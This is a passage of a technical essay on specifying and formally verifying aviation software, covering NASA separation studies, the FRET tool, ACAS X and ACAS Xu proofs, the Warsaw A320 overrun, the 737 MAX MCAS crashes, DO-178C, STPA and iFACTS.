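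Realizability asks whether software could satisfy the formula whatever its environment does. The landing formula is realizable, because a program can grant permission constantly. Now add the rule that the software grants permission only when the runway is clear:

G (grant → clear)

The two formulas are satisfiable together, since the runway might always be clear. But the software does not control the runway, and if a broken-down aircraft blocks it forever, no program can satisfy both. Adding a domain assumption, G F clear, meaning that the runway always becomes clear again, fixes this. A program that remembers each request and waits for the next clear moment then satisfies both formulas. Checking realizability takes much more computation than checking satisfiability. In the worst case, the time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formulas, so practical tools often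 accept only restricted kinds of formulas.

The repaired landing rules pass all these tests, yet they allow the software to clear two aircraft to land on the same runway at the same time. Rozier describes another check, coverage, which looks for parts of a design that no requirement depends on. If the designers had built a runway queue that could be removed without breaking any formula, coverage would point to a missing rule, but it would not help if they had never thought of a queue.

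### Comparing 1,620 designs

NASA was also considering aircraft that use onboard software to detect and resolve conflicts themselves. They would share the sky with aircraft that rely on the ground for separation. *Model Checking at Scale* (Gario, Cimatti and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of dividing responsibility for separation. It described each design by six choices, including the mix of aircraft, who separates the self-separating ones, how much of their intended paths aircraft share, and which type gives way. There were 20,250 possible combinations, from which NASA's experts picked the 1,620 they considered most informative.

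The team built one model with adjustable settings and generated all 1,620 designs from it. The resulting models averaged 10¹⁰⁷ states, and the team checked each model against 346 properties. About two-thirds of the properties tested the model itself, for example whether aircraft can come too close when nothing prevents it, and whether each of 95 possible faults can occur. The rest tested the quality of the design, above all whether aircraft always stay separated.

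Most designs met that requirement as long as nothing failed. The analysis also found that any one of three conditions guarantees it: all aircraft rely on the ground, the ground handles the self-separating aircraft's distant conflicts, or the ground handles their near ones.

The model checker reproduced two known problems. Two aircraft in conflict could both move into the same free airspace. Aircraft resolving two separate conflicts could also move to the same place and create a new conflict.

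A third problem was new. Some designs let a self-separating aircraft ask the ground to take over but did not notify the other aircraft, which kept treating it as self-separating while it followed instructions from the ground. Every design with this option failed, except those where the team had assumed that the on-board software resolves conflicts between self-separating aircraft. Gario and colleagues suggested either relaying the request to the other aircraft or having the ground software allow for them still treating the aircraft as self-separating. As with the two faults in the TSAFE protocol, a pilot or program acted correctly on outdated information about who was in control or what the plan was.

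### Rozier's case that specification is the bottleneck

Rozier, who worked on both studies, draws partly on them to claim that specification is the biggest bottleneck. A model checker needs a model of the system and formulas that state its requirements. Rozier is more hopeful about the model, because synthesis tools may eventually construct a design directly from the formulas, but someone would still have to supply the formulas.

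According to Rozier, specifying requirements is hard at NASA partly because engineers design some critical systems without writing what a specialist would call formal requirements, and for others write them only when testing begins. Existing documents often mix how a system works, how it should behave and why it complies with the rules, sometimes in one sentence. Tools can extract specifications from code, but only once the code exists, and the code is then judged against itself. Waiting that long also makes faults more expensive to fix. Rozier cites estimates that 70 percent of faults enter in the early design phases, that only 3.5 percent are found then, and that removing a fault in the last phases costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early.

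Much of the labour in the two air traffic studies went into the models. Zhao and Rozier spent about three person-months building theirs, and Gario and colleagues say modelling takes the most effort of any part of the process. The fairness constraint is better evidence that formulas are hard to get right. Specialists wrote it and it looked reasonable, but it made a requirement true of every design, and without a special test they would have reported a meaningless success.

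### Writing requirements in FRET

One remedy that Rozier discusses is to have system designers write formal requirements themselves, which takes training. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, makes this easier. The designer writes in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) gives the order of a sentence as scope, condition, component, "shall", timing and response. The landing requirement might read:

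In arrival mode, when request, the controller shall within 60 seconds satisfy grant.

"Arrival mode" is the scope, the request is the condition, and the 60 seconds are the timing. An author may leave out any of these three, but must name a component and a response.

English sentences like this one leave questions open, such as whether a repeated request restarts the 60 seconds. FRET therefore explains its interpretation in words and a diagram, and has a simulator for trying out examples (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022). It can also check realizability. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes a team's use of FRET on an aircraft engine controller. The team's industrial partner found the FRETISH versions "much more clear" than the original English, and valued the tool because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning". The paper also reports that FRETISH lacked the logical expressions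 "for all" and "there exists". Without them, an author has to write a separate rule for each pair of aircraft instead of one rule that covers any two.

FRET lets authors link a broad "parent" requirement to more detailed "children". *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which uses a newer version of the tool, notes that these links are only for organisation. They have no logical meaning, so they do not establish that the children are sufficient for the parent. Authors must also choose the requirements themselves. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reviews four projects that used the tool, and still describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks.

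### ACAS X: an optimised table

For ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, researchers proved that a set of rules was sufficient to prevent collisions under stated assumptions. Like TCAS, the version for airliners advises pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had a computer work out which advice to give instead of writing the rules by hand. They built a Markov decision process, which models the probabilities of what two aircraft will do next, with or without an advisory. They assigned a large penalty to a collision and a small one to each advisory, and the computer found the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The unit looks up the results in a table during flight.

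Pilots could read the AND/OR tables in the TCAS II specification and object to a column. The ACAS X table contains scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of distances, speeds, directions and previous advisories, but not the reasons for them. A low expected penalty also doesn't rule out a collision in a particular situation, because the optimiser weighs collisions against needless alarms.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, observe that collision avoidance is popular with verification researchers because its specification is clear. Two aircraft must not have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. As with TCAS II, no system can meet this requirement in every case, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre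 to help. The team therefore asked, for each advisory, which positions and speeds guarantee that a pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision.

The answer depends on the domain assumptions, which are:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed, and its rate of climb or descent does not change.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
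- The unit knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and accelerates up or down at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the figures are 3 seconds and g/3.

### Regions that are safe for all time

Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. The least that a compliant pilot can do is accelerate upwards at exactly g/4 and then climb at exactly 1,500 feet a minute. Any other permitted response keeps the aircraft at or above this lowest path. Let y(t) be the height gained on the lowest path after t seconds. Take an intruder in level flight that starts at horizontal distance r and height h relative to the pilot's aircraft, and approaches head-on at speed v. The pilot will pass over it safely if, at every future moment t,

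|r − vt| > 500 feet, or h < y(t) − 100 feet

The advisory's safe region consists of the positions for which the intruder is always either far enough away horizontally or far enough below the lowest path.

The pilot's response matters a great deal. Suppose that both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, approaching head-on at a combined 1,600 feet a second, about 950 knots. The formula then gives:

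| Pilot's response to "climb" | Time until 100 feet above the intruder | Distance needed when the advisory begins |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs at once | 5.6 seconds | 1.5 nautical miles |
| Stays level for 3 seconds, then climbs | 8.6 seconds | 2.3 nautical miles |
| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for 3 seconds, then climbs | 17.1 seconds | 4.6 nautical miles |

Jeannin and colleagues allowed for the behaviour in the last row when they included a delay, because a pilot who has not yet reacted might be doing anything within that limit. This makes the guarantee stronger but the safe region much smaller.

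To prove that the regions are right, the team modeled the encounter as a program that runs in a loop. On each pass, the unit keeps its current advisory or issues a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot then accelerates in any way that complies, and both aircraft move according to the equations of motion. Using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, the team proved that no near mid-air collision occurs, however long the program runs. The proof treats the speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so nobody has to repeat it when the numbers change.

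This is Zave and Jackson's condition applied to a real problem. W is the list of assumptions, S is the rule that the unit issues only advisories whose safe region contains the intruder, and R is the requirement that the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision.

### Comparing the rule with the real table

The developers had not built ACAS X to follow this rule, so Jeannin and colleagues had to find out where its table agreed with the rule. Because a computer can't test every future moment separately for billions of situations, the team rewrote the condition as inequalities about the present positions and speeds, and proved the two versions equivalent.

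With a 3-second delay, the table's advice broke the rule at 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3 percent, even though another advisory would have satisfied it. The team called these points counterexamples. The other 97.7 percent were not all safe, because they include points where no advisory satisfied the rule. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counts those points separately. Among about 196 billion points where no advisory was yet in force, it reports about 15 billion counterexamples and another 10 to 13 billion points without any provably safe advice.

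In one counterexample from 2015, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass each other's height while still well apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft meet with only 67 feet of vertical separation. This happened largely because the table inaccurately estimated when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate. Simulation could also reveal such errors, and the developers had independently used it to find a similar fault described in the 2016 paper.

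Many of the other counterexamples arose because the rule required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if the danger persists. When the developers ran test encounters based on the counterexamples through their full system, it resolved many of them with later advisories. The rule was sufficient for safety, but it prohibited behavior the designers intended because it left out their aim of avoiding needless alarms.

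For the 2016 paper, the team defined a more permissive rule, under which an advisory is "safeable" if the pilot can follow it for now and a later advisory can still prevent a near mid-air collision. The team proved that this rule is also sufficient. The number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

The remaining cases were more serious, because later advice might come too late. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 1,500 feet away, 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent ACAS X can later advise is 2,500 feet a minute, which is too slow to stay clear of the intruder, and by then it is also too late to climb. Advising the pilot at the start not to descend would have worked.

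Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into short test encounters and gave them to the developers. They also discussed building the safe regions into ACAS X, for example by having the unit replace any advisory that breaks the rule. They caution that some counterexamples are harmless, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

The comparison also left parts of ACAS X unexamined. In flight, the unit interpolates between points in the table, and an advisory can score best between several points even if it is not best at any of them. The unit also adjusts the scores when the ground is near or when it has to coordinate with another unit, and the comparison ignored those adjustments. So the team proved that the rule is sufficient but only tested the table against it, though very thoroughly.

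The assumption that the intruder flies straight excludes accidents like Überlingen, where both aircraft were changing height. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer dropped this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022). They treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently, and the intruder's pilot may do the worst thing possible, out of confusion rather than malice. They prove that from certain positions, the other pilot can always avoid a collision. They still have to assume a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre another can always hit it.

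### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks that together need about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

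In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver they had built for neural networks. One of the properties is that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The work was an early demonstration that such properties could be proved, and the networks became a standard test for later tools.

Each property concerns a single decision by a network. The one about turning doesn't require the turn to be early enough, or rule out the network ordering the opposite turn a second later. The properties also don't describe how aircraft move, so proving all ten would not show that aircraft stay apart. They were true-or-false statements that a solver could check, but nobody had shown that they were sufficient.

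Later researchers studied the closed loop, in which the network's advice moves the aircraft and the new positions determine its next advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved safety for two simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed that the original 45 networks can cause collisions. Bak and Tran started from every situation in which the aircraft are already too close, and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier situations could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. Whenever they found a path back to a starting point more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) away, they made the grid finer,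 until they had examples in which the original networks also cause collisions without rounding.

Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the networks, including perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight. The failure is convincing because more realistic assumptions would add danger. However, it applies to a compressed early prototype, not to ACAS Xu as a whole. With tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft carrying the system, they were able to prove the rounded version safe.

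*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether neural networks that advise climbs and descents ever issue an advisory forbidden by the rule that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. As in 2017, the solver only has to examine the network's inputs and outputs, without following the aircraft through the encounter. But this time there is a proof that any system satisfying the property prevents near mid-air collisions for all time, as long as the intruder flies straight and the pilot complies.

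## Warsaw and the 737 MAX: accidents in software that did what it was told

People who argue that requirements are the hard part often cite accidents in which the software worked as specified and the aircraft still crashed. The Überlingen collision, which involved the TCAS reversal rule, is one example, but the overrun of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 are better known. Official investigators described the Warsaw overrun and the first MAX crash in enough detail to check how far the claim holds.

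### The A320's test for having landed

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

An A320 has three means of slowing down after it lands. Ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings, destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed in the air could bring the aircraft down, so the software locks them until sensors indicate that it is on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

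- The spoilers extend if each of the two main landing gear legs carries at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The brakes work once the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 0.8 times a reference speed, which the brake computer calculates. (Elsewhere, the Main Commission gives this threshold as 72 knots.)

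The load condition looks easy to meet. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, so the two legs together had to carry only about a fifth of its weight.

Air traffic control had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots followed their airline's manual and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and by the time they landed they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, well over the A320's limit of 10. The flight recorder gives this sequence:

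| Seconds after first contact | Metres from the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right leg touches down and its shock absorber compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 | The nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | The pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | The left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | The spoilers are fully extended |
| about 13 | about 1,830 | The wheel brakes start to work |
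| 14 | 1,900 | The engines reach full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The load condition failed because the aircraft landed banked and fast. The right leg touched first, and the wings still produced so much lift that the left leg did not carry the required 6,300 kg until the airspeed had dropped to 136 knots. The spoilers would have removed that lift, but they could not extend until the weight was on the wheels.

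The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers without any load on the legs. But the left wheels had little or no grip during those nine seconds on the runway, which was covered in water. At high speed, a tyre can ride on a film of water and turn slowly or not at all, which pilots call aquaplaning. The Main Commission thought aquaplaning had probably affected the landing from the start. The pilots, who believed both legs were down, pressed the brake pedals after the first contact and got no response. They had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

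Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warns that nobody can judge whether an effect like this mattered without numbers. The recorder data show that the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.9 metres per second every second once the left shock absorber had compressed. By a rough calculation, braking at that rate from the first contact would have stopped it about 40 metres before the end of the runway. Without the delay, the aircraft might therefore have stayed on the runway, but only just. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could still have abandoned the landing, and said that the aircraft's design had also affected what they could do.

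The spoilers and reversers behaved as the listed conditions required. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study letting crews use both in an emergency whatever the sensors indicate, which would change the requirements. However, the commission did not compare the program with a requirements document, and it gave two versions of the brake condition, so it is unclear what the brakes were supposed to do.

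Whether the software met its specification also depends on which document counts as the specification. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin treats the pilots' manual as one. According to the manual, armed spoilers extend when the main landing gear touches down and the thrust levers are at idle, but it is unclear whether one leg touching down is enough. If it is, the spoilers extended later than the manual describes, even though they extended when the software was designed to extend them. Ladkin recommends using separate variables for "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown". Anyone who sees both names has a reason to ask when the two could differ, and so to question the domain assumption that failed at Warsaw.

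### MCAS and its hazard rating

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the 29 October 2018 crash of Lion Air flight 610, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) gives two reasons for MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

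MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

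In late 2012, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It assumed the pilots would notice at once, respond within 3 seconds, hold the nose up with the control column, and then use the trim switches to relieve the force on the column. It therefore rated the failure "major", the second lowest of four grades. In 2016, Boeing raised the limit on a single MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speeds and kept the rating. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the larger movement in a simulator. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilots would cancel each movement.

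The rating determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. Failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis, which trace how individual faults lead to a failure, were compulsory only for the two higher grades, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT says that failure modes and effects analysis could have identified MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. Because MCAS was rated lower, Boeing did not have to do the analysis most likely to show that the rating was too low.

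The rating also set how often the failure was allowed to happen. KNKT puts the limit for a major failure at 1 in 100,000 flight hours, and for a hazardous one at 1 in 10 million. It estimates that the MAX fleet had one sensor failure in about a million hours of sensor use, which meets the first limit but not the second. But an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the whole 737 fleet had 25 stall warnings, most of them caused by faulty sensors. That rate is about 1 in 10 million, roughly the hazardous limit. On either estimate, a single sensor would fail far too often to meet the limit for a catastrophic failure, which is 1 in a billion.

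On flight 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down again and again. The captain pulled back on the column within 2 seconds of the first activation, as Boeing had assumed, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds. On other 737s, pulling back interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but on the MAX Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was active.

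The captain kept control by trimming repeatedly, then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel each MCAS movement. The force needed on the column rose past 100 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find that they had to switch off the electric trim.

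Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced none of the other warnings that such a fault would trigger. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that the pilots in both MAX crashes had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment. It also found that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to consider several alerts at once.

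KNKT traces the MCAS activations to the faulty reading and the decision to rely on one sensor, not to a programming error. This is consistent with MCAS having done what its requirements specified. But another program on the same aircraft failed to meet its requirements. Boeing required every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. A supplier delivered software that showed the alert only if the airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the mistake before the aircraft entered service.

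The sensor readings on flight 610 were 21 degrees apart, so the alert should have appeared. Boeing maintained that the alert was not a safety feature, but KNKT concluded that its absence made the fault harder for the crew and the mechanics to diagnose. The missing alert was an ordinary verification failure, because the requirement was right and the software did not implement it.

### Counting errors instead of accidents

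Accidents cannot show whether requirements errors are more common than coding errors, because investigators see only the errors that survived certification. In an invented example, a project begins with 900 coding errors and 100 requirements errors. Testing against the requirements removes 99 percent of the coding errors but only 10 percent of the requirements errors, because a test based on a wrong requirement checks for the wrong behaviour. That leaves 9 coding errors and 90 requirements errors, so the share of requirements errors has risen from one in ten to ten in eleven. Any process that is much better at removing coding errors than requirements errors will shift the proportions in this direction.

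Researchers can avoid part of this problem by counting errors that engineers catch before a system enters service. Robyn Lutz did so for two NASA planetary spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993). Of the errors found during integration and system testing, Lutz classed 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The most common causes were differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft.

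These results do not depend on which errors happened to cause an accident, but they do depend on the stage of testing, because programmers normally test their own modules before integration and would already have removed many coding errors. The second cause also covers more than bad requirements, since a programmer can misunderstand an interface even if the document describes it correctly.

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski (2003) used an institutional database of anomaly reports to follow seven spacecraft after launch. They looked for critical changes to requirements that nobody had anticipated. To their surprise, engineers rarely made these changes to correct an existing requirement. They usually added a new one to handle a rare event or to compensate for hardware that had failed or had limits. The study included only anomalies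 that led to a change in requirements, so it cannot show what share of anomalies came from coding errors. An added requirement also does not always mean that someone had overlooked something. If a part breaks in an unforeseeable way, the need to work around it arises only then.

The counts support a narrower claim than the accidents seem to, which is that many of the dangerous errors left after testing are in the requirements or in people's understanding of them. It is sensible to look there next. But coding errors are scarce at that stage partly because engineers have worked so hard to remove them, and a team that cut back on verification would have more. The missing alert on the MAX also shows that certification does not remove every coding error.

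### DO-178C and ARP4754B

Aviation has a separate standard for each of the two kinds of error. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers software. A team starts with the requirements that systems engineers assigned to the software, refines them into more detailed requirements and then into code, and checks each level against the one above. It tests the program against every requirement and measures how much of the code the tests run. The standard calls for more of these checks when a failure would have worse consequences.

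ARP4754B, which SAE International published in 2023, covers the earlier work of deciding what each aircraft system must do and dividing that between hardware and software. This work includes validating the requirements, many of which come from the safety assessments described in a companion standard, ARP4761. For the A320's spoilers, DO-178C's checks would establish whether the software extends them when both legs carry 6,300 kg, while validation under ARP4754B would address whether that is the right condition. Under DO-178C, programmers who introduce a requirement that does not come from the level above must pass it back to the people assessing the system's safety.

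DO-178C's checks should catch errors like the missing alert on the MAX, but the MCAS rating came from the system safety assessment, which DO-178C doesn't cover. The first version of ARP4754 appeared in 1996, eight years after the A320 entered service, so the engineers who designed the A320's braking logic had no such standard to follow. According to KNKT, Boeing did follow ARP4761 in assessing MCAS, and its assumptions about pilots were standard in the industry. An engineer could carry out every step and still reach the wrong rating, because the assumed 3-second pilot response was an input to the process.

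### Applying STPA to the Warsaw braking logic

The main remedy for missing requirements is hazard analysis, in which engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to what each part of the system must do. One kind is functional hazard assessment, which engineers used on MCAS. They ask what would happen if each function of a system stopped or acted when it should not, and rate how severe the result would be.

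Leveson, who led the work on the TCAS II specification, later developed another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps and also looks for accidents in which nothing has failed. That suits Warsaw, where the load sensor on the left leg correctly registered that the leg was carrying too little weight.

The first step is to define the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses are deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft. One hazard is that an aircraft on the runway cannot stop before the end. The other is that an aircraft in the air loses lift or thrust because its spoilers or reversers deploy. The A320's designers had clearly considered the second hazard, since the lock exists to prevent it.

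The second step is to draw the control structure. The pilots arm the spoilers and select reverse thrust. The braking logic sends commands to the spoilers and reversers, and receives measurements of the load on each landing gear leg and the speed of the wheels. The pilots learn what the aircraft is doing from their instruments and what they feel. At Warsaw, the bounce on the right leg gave them the impression that both legs were down, so the pilots and the software had different information about the landing.

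**3. Find the unsafe commands.** The analyst takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "extend the spoilers", they are:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The logic does not give the command | The aircraft lands, keeps too much lift and cannot stop in time |
| The logic gives it in the wrong situation | The spoilers extend in flight and the aircraft drops |
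| The logic gives it too early or too late | The spoilers extend nine seconds after the wheels touch |
| The logic stops it too soon or continues it too long | The spoilers retract during a bounce, and the wings lift the aircraft again |

Each row yields a requirement. From the third, the analyst might write that the spoilers must extend within a certain number of seconds after the first wheel touches the runway. Someone has to choose that number, and at Warsaw the aircraft was covering about 85 metres of runway every second.

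**4. Explaining how each unsafe command could happen.** The analyst goes through the logic's inputs to find why it might not extend the spoilers after a landing. A leg might carry too little weight because the aircraft is banked, light or still fast enough to fly. The wheels might turn too slowly because of water, ice or a seized brake. If both problems occur in the same landing, the spoilers stay down.

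The analyst then tests possible remedies against both hazards. Letting the spoilers extend when only one leg is loaded would have helped at Warsaw, but a single stuck switch might then extend them in flight. The analyst could also require a radio altimeter reading close to zero, which the aircraft had throughout the nine seconds. That reading would not be enough by itself because, according to the TCAS II specification, the altimeter can wrongly show a height of zero without indicating a fault. The rule would have to require both a loaded leg and a near-zero reading, and the analyst would repeat the third and fourth steps for the new design.

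Analysts using STPA treat pilots as controllers too, and consider what they might believe when they act. For MCAS, they would consider how a pilot who didn't know the system existed would interpret a shaking control column, two different airspeed readings and a nose that keeps dropping. They would then investigate the 3-second response instead of assuming it.

The third step is complete when every command in the diagram has all four rows, which an analyst can check. The other steps have no such test. People choose the losses and draw the diagram, and if they leave out a controller or a source of information, the table will have no rows for it. In the fourth step, any number of circumstances might matter, in any combination. Bank and water are easy to list after reading about Warsaw, but an analyst in the 1980s would also have had to combine them with a tailwind over the limit that the pilots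 did not react to, and a speed increase of 20 knots, which Lufthansa's manual allowed although Airbus's allowed only 15. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway that Poland's official guide to its airports did not mention.

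## iFACTS, seL4 and PDF: where full specifications exist and where they do not

Hazard analysis can reveal a rule engineers have missed, but it assumes that they can write all the rules down. An older objection is that for large working systems they can't, or that the specification would be too long and unstable to be worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) concluded that program verification was "bound to fail". They singled out air traffic control because supporters of verification had named it as a field where the stakes would justify any effort.

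Air traffic controllers at Swanwick, in southern England, have used iFACTS since 2011, and its formal specification runs to thousands of pages. Researchers have also proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel, meets its full specification. But a research company spent several years formalising the PDF file format without producing a specification that people accept.

### The objection of 1979

De Millo and colleagues wrote mostly about proofs. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, put it in their own words and use the result. They argued that nobody would do that with a program's proof, because the proof for 300 lines of code might run to 20,000 tedious lines.

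They also complained that the specifications of real systems are often "of the same order of magnitude as the systems themselves" and change daily or even hourly, whereas the specification of an algorithm is short and may stay the same for decades. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill.

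Two further objections apply to specifications of any size. First, what people want is informal and a program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other, and no proof covers that step. Second, comparing a program with its specification is informative only if people derived the two independently, but in practice, when a program fails, programmers change either the program or the specification in light of the other.

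In 1979 they could add that nobody had yet verified a single working system.

### CDIS and iFACTS

The British company Praxis built an early counterexample, CDIS, which gave London's air traffic controllers flight, weather and airport information. Praxis wrote the specification in VDM, a formal notation based on logic and set theory. Pfleeger and Hatton examined the project's fault records in *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (1997). After delivery, users reported about 0.8 problems per thousand lines of code, which was low for the time. The parts that Praxis had designed formally had about as many faults as the rest before delivery, and fewer afterwards.

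The notation is hard to credit with this, because Praxis also tested the code thoroughly and nobody set up a comparison in advance. Pfleeger and Hatton themselves complain that people tend to think of evaluating a method only after using it. A later article, *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, calls their results inconclusive.

The same company, by then part of Altran, built the much larger iFACTS for the control centre at Swanwick, which handles about 5,500 flights a day. iFACTS predicts aircraft paths and warns controllers of conflicts up to about 15 minutes ahead. Work on the requirements began in April 2005, and the system was in full operation by December 2011.

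Its specification is in Z, another notation based on set theory, with a commentary in English. A Z specification describes the information that the system holds, and how each operation changes it. Suppose a controller clears a flight to a new level. An author could write the effect as

cleared′ = cleared ⊕ {flight ↦ level}

where "cleared" is a table giving the level of each flight, and the prime mark means its value after the operation. The symbol ⊕ means that the new table is the same as the old one except for the entry on its right. A sentence in English might leave a programmer wondering whether other flights' levels could change as well, but the formula settles it.

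Chapman writes in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS* that the whole specification would fill over 4,000 pages if printed. In *Formal Methods Considered Normal*, Barnes and Wallenburg (2018) report over 3,000 pages for the main documents, with more than 40,000 lines of Z. By comparison, the pseudocode for TCAS II filled about 300 pages. The iFACTS code has 529,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, or about 250,000 counting only declarations and statements.

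The specification team peaked at 12 people, four of them from NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control. The implementation team peaked at 130. These figures don't measure the total labour that went into each task.

Altran taught 57 engineers to read Z in a three-day course, and they became reasonably fluent after a week on the job. Air traffic controllers also learned to read Z so that they could review the specification, which Chapman calls essential. Learning to write Z took three months of practice, and Barnes and Wallenburg list finding good authors among the main difficulties.

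### What the iFACTS proofs cover

Most of the code is in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada without the features that are hard to analyse. For each operation that could go wrong, the SPARK tools generate a verification condition, a statement that must be true for the operation to be safe. If a program divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed, for example, the condition is that the closing speed is never zero at that point.

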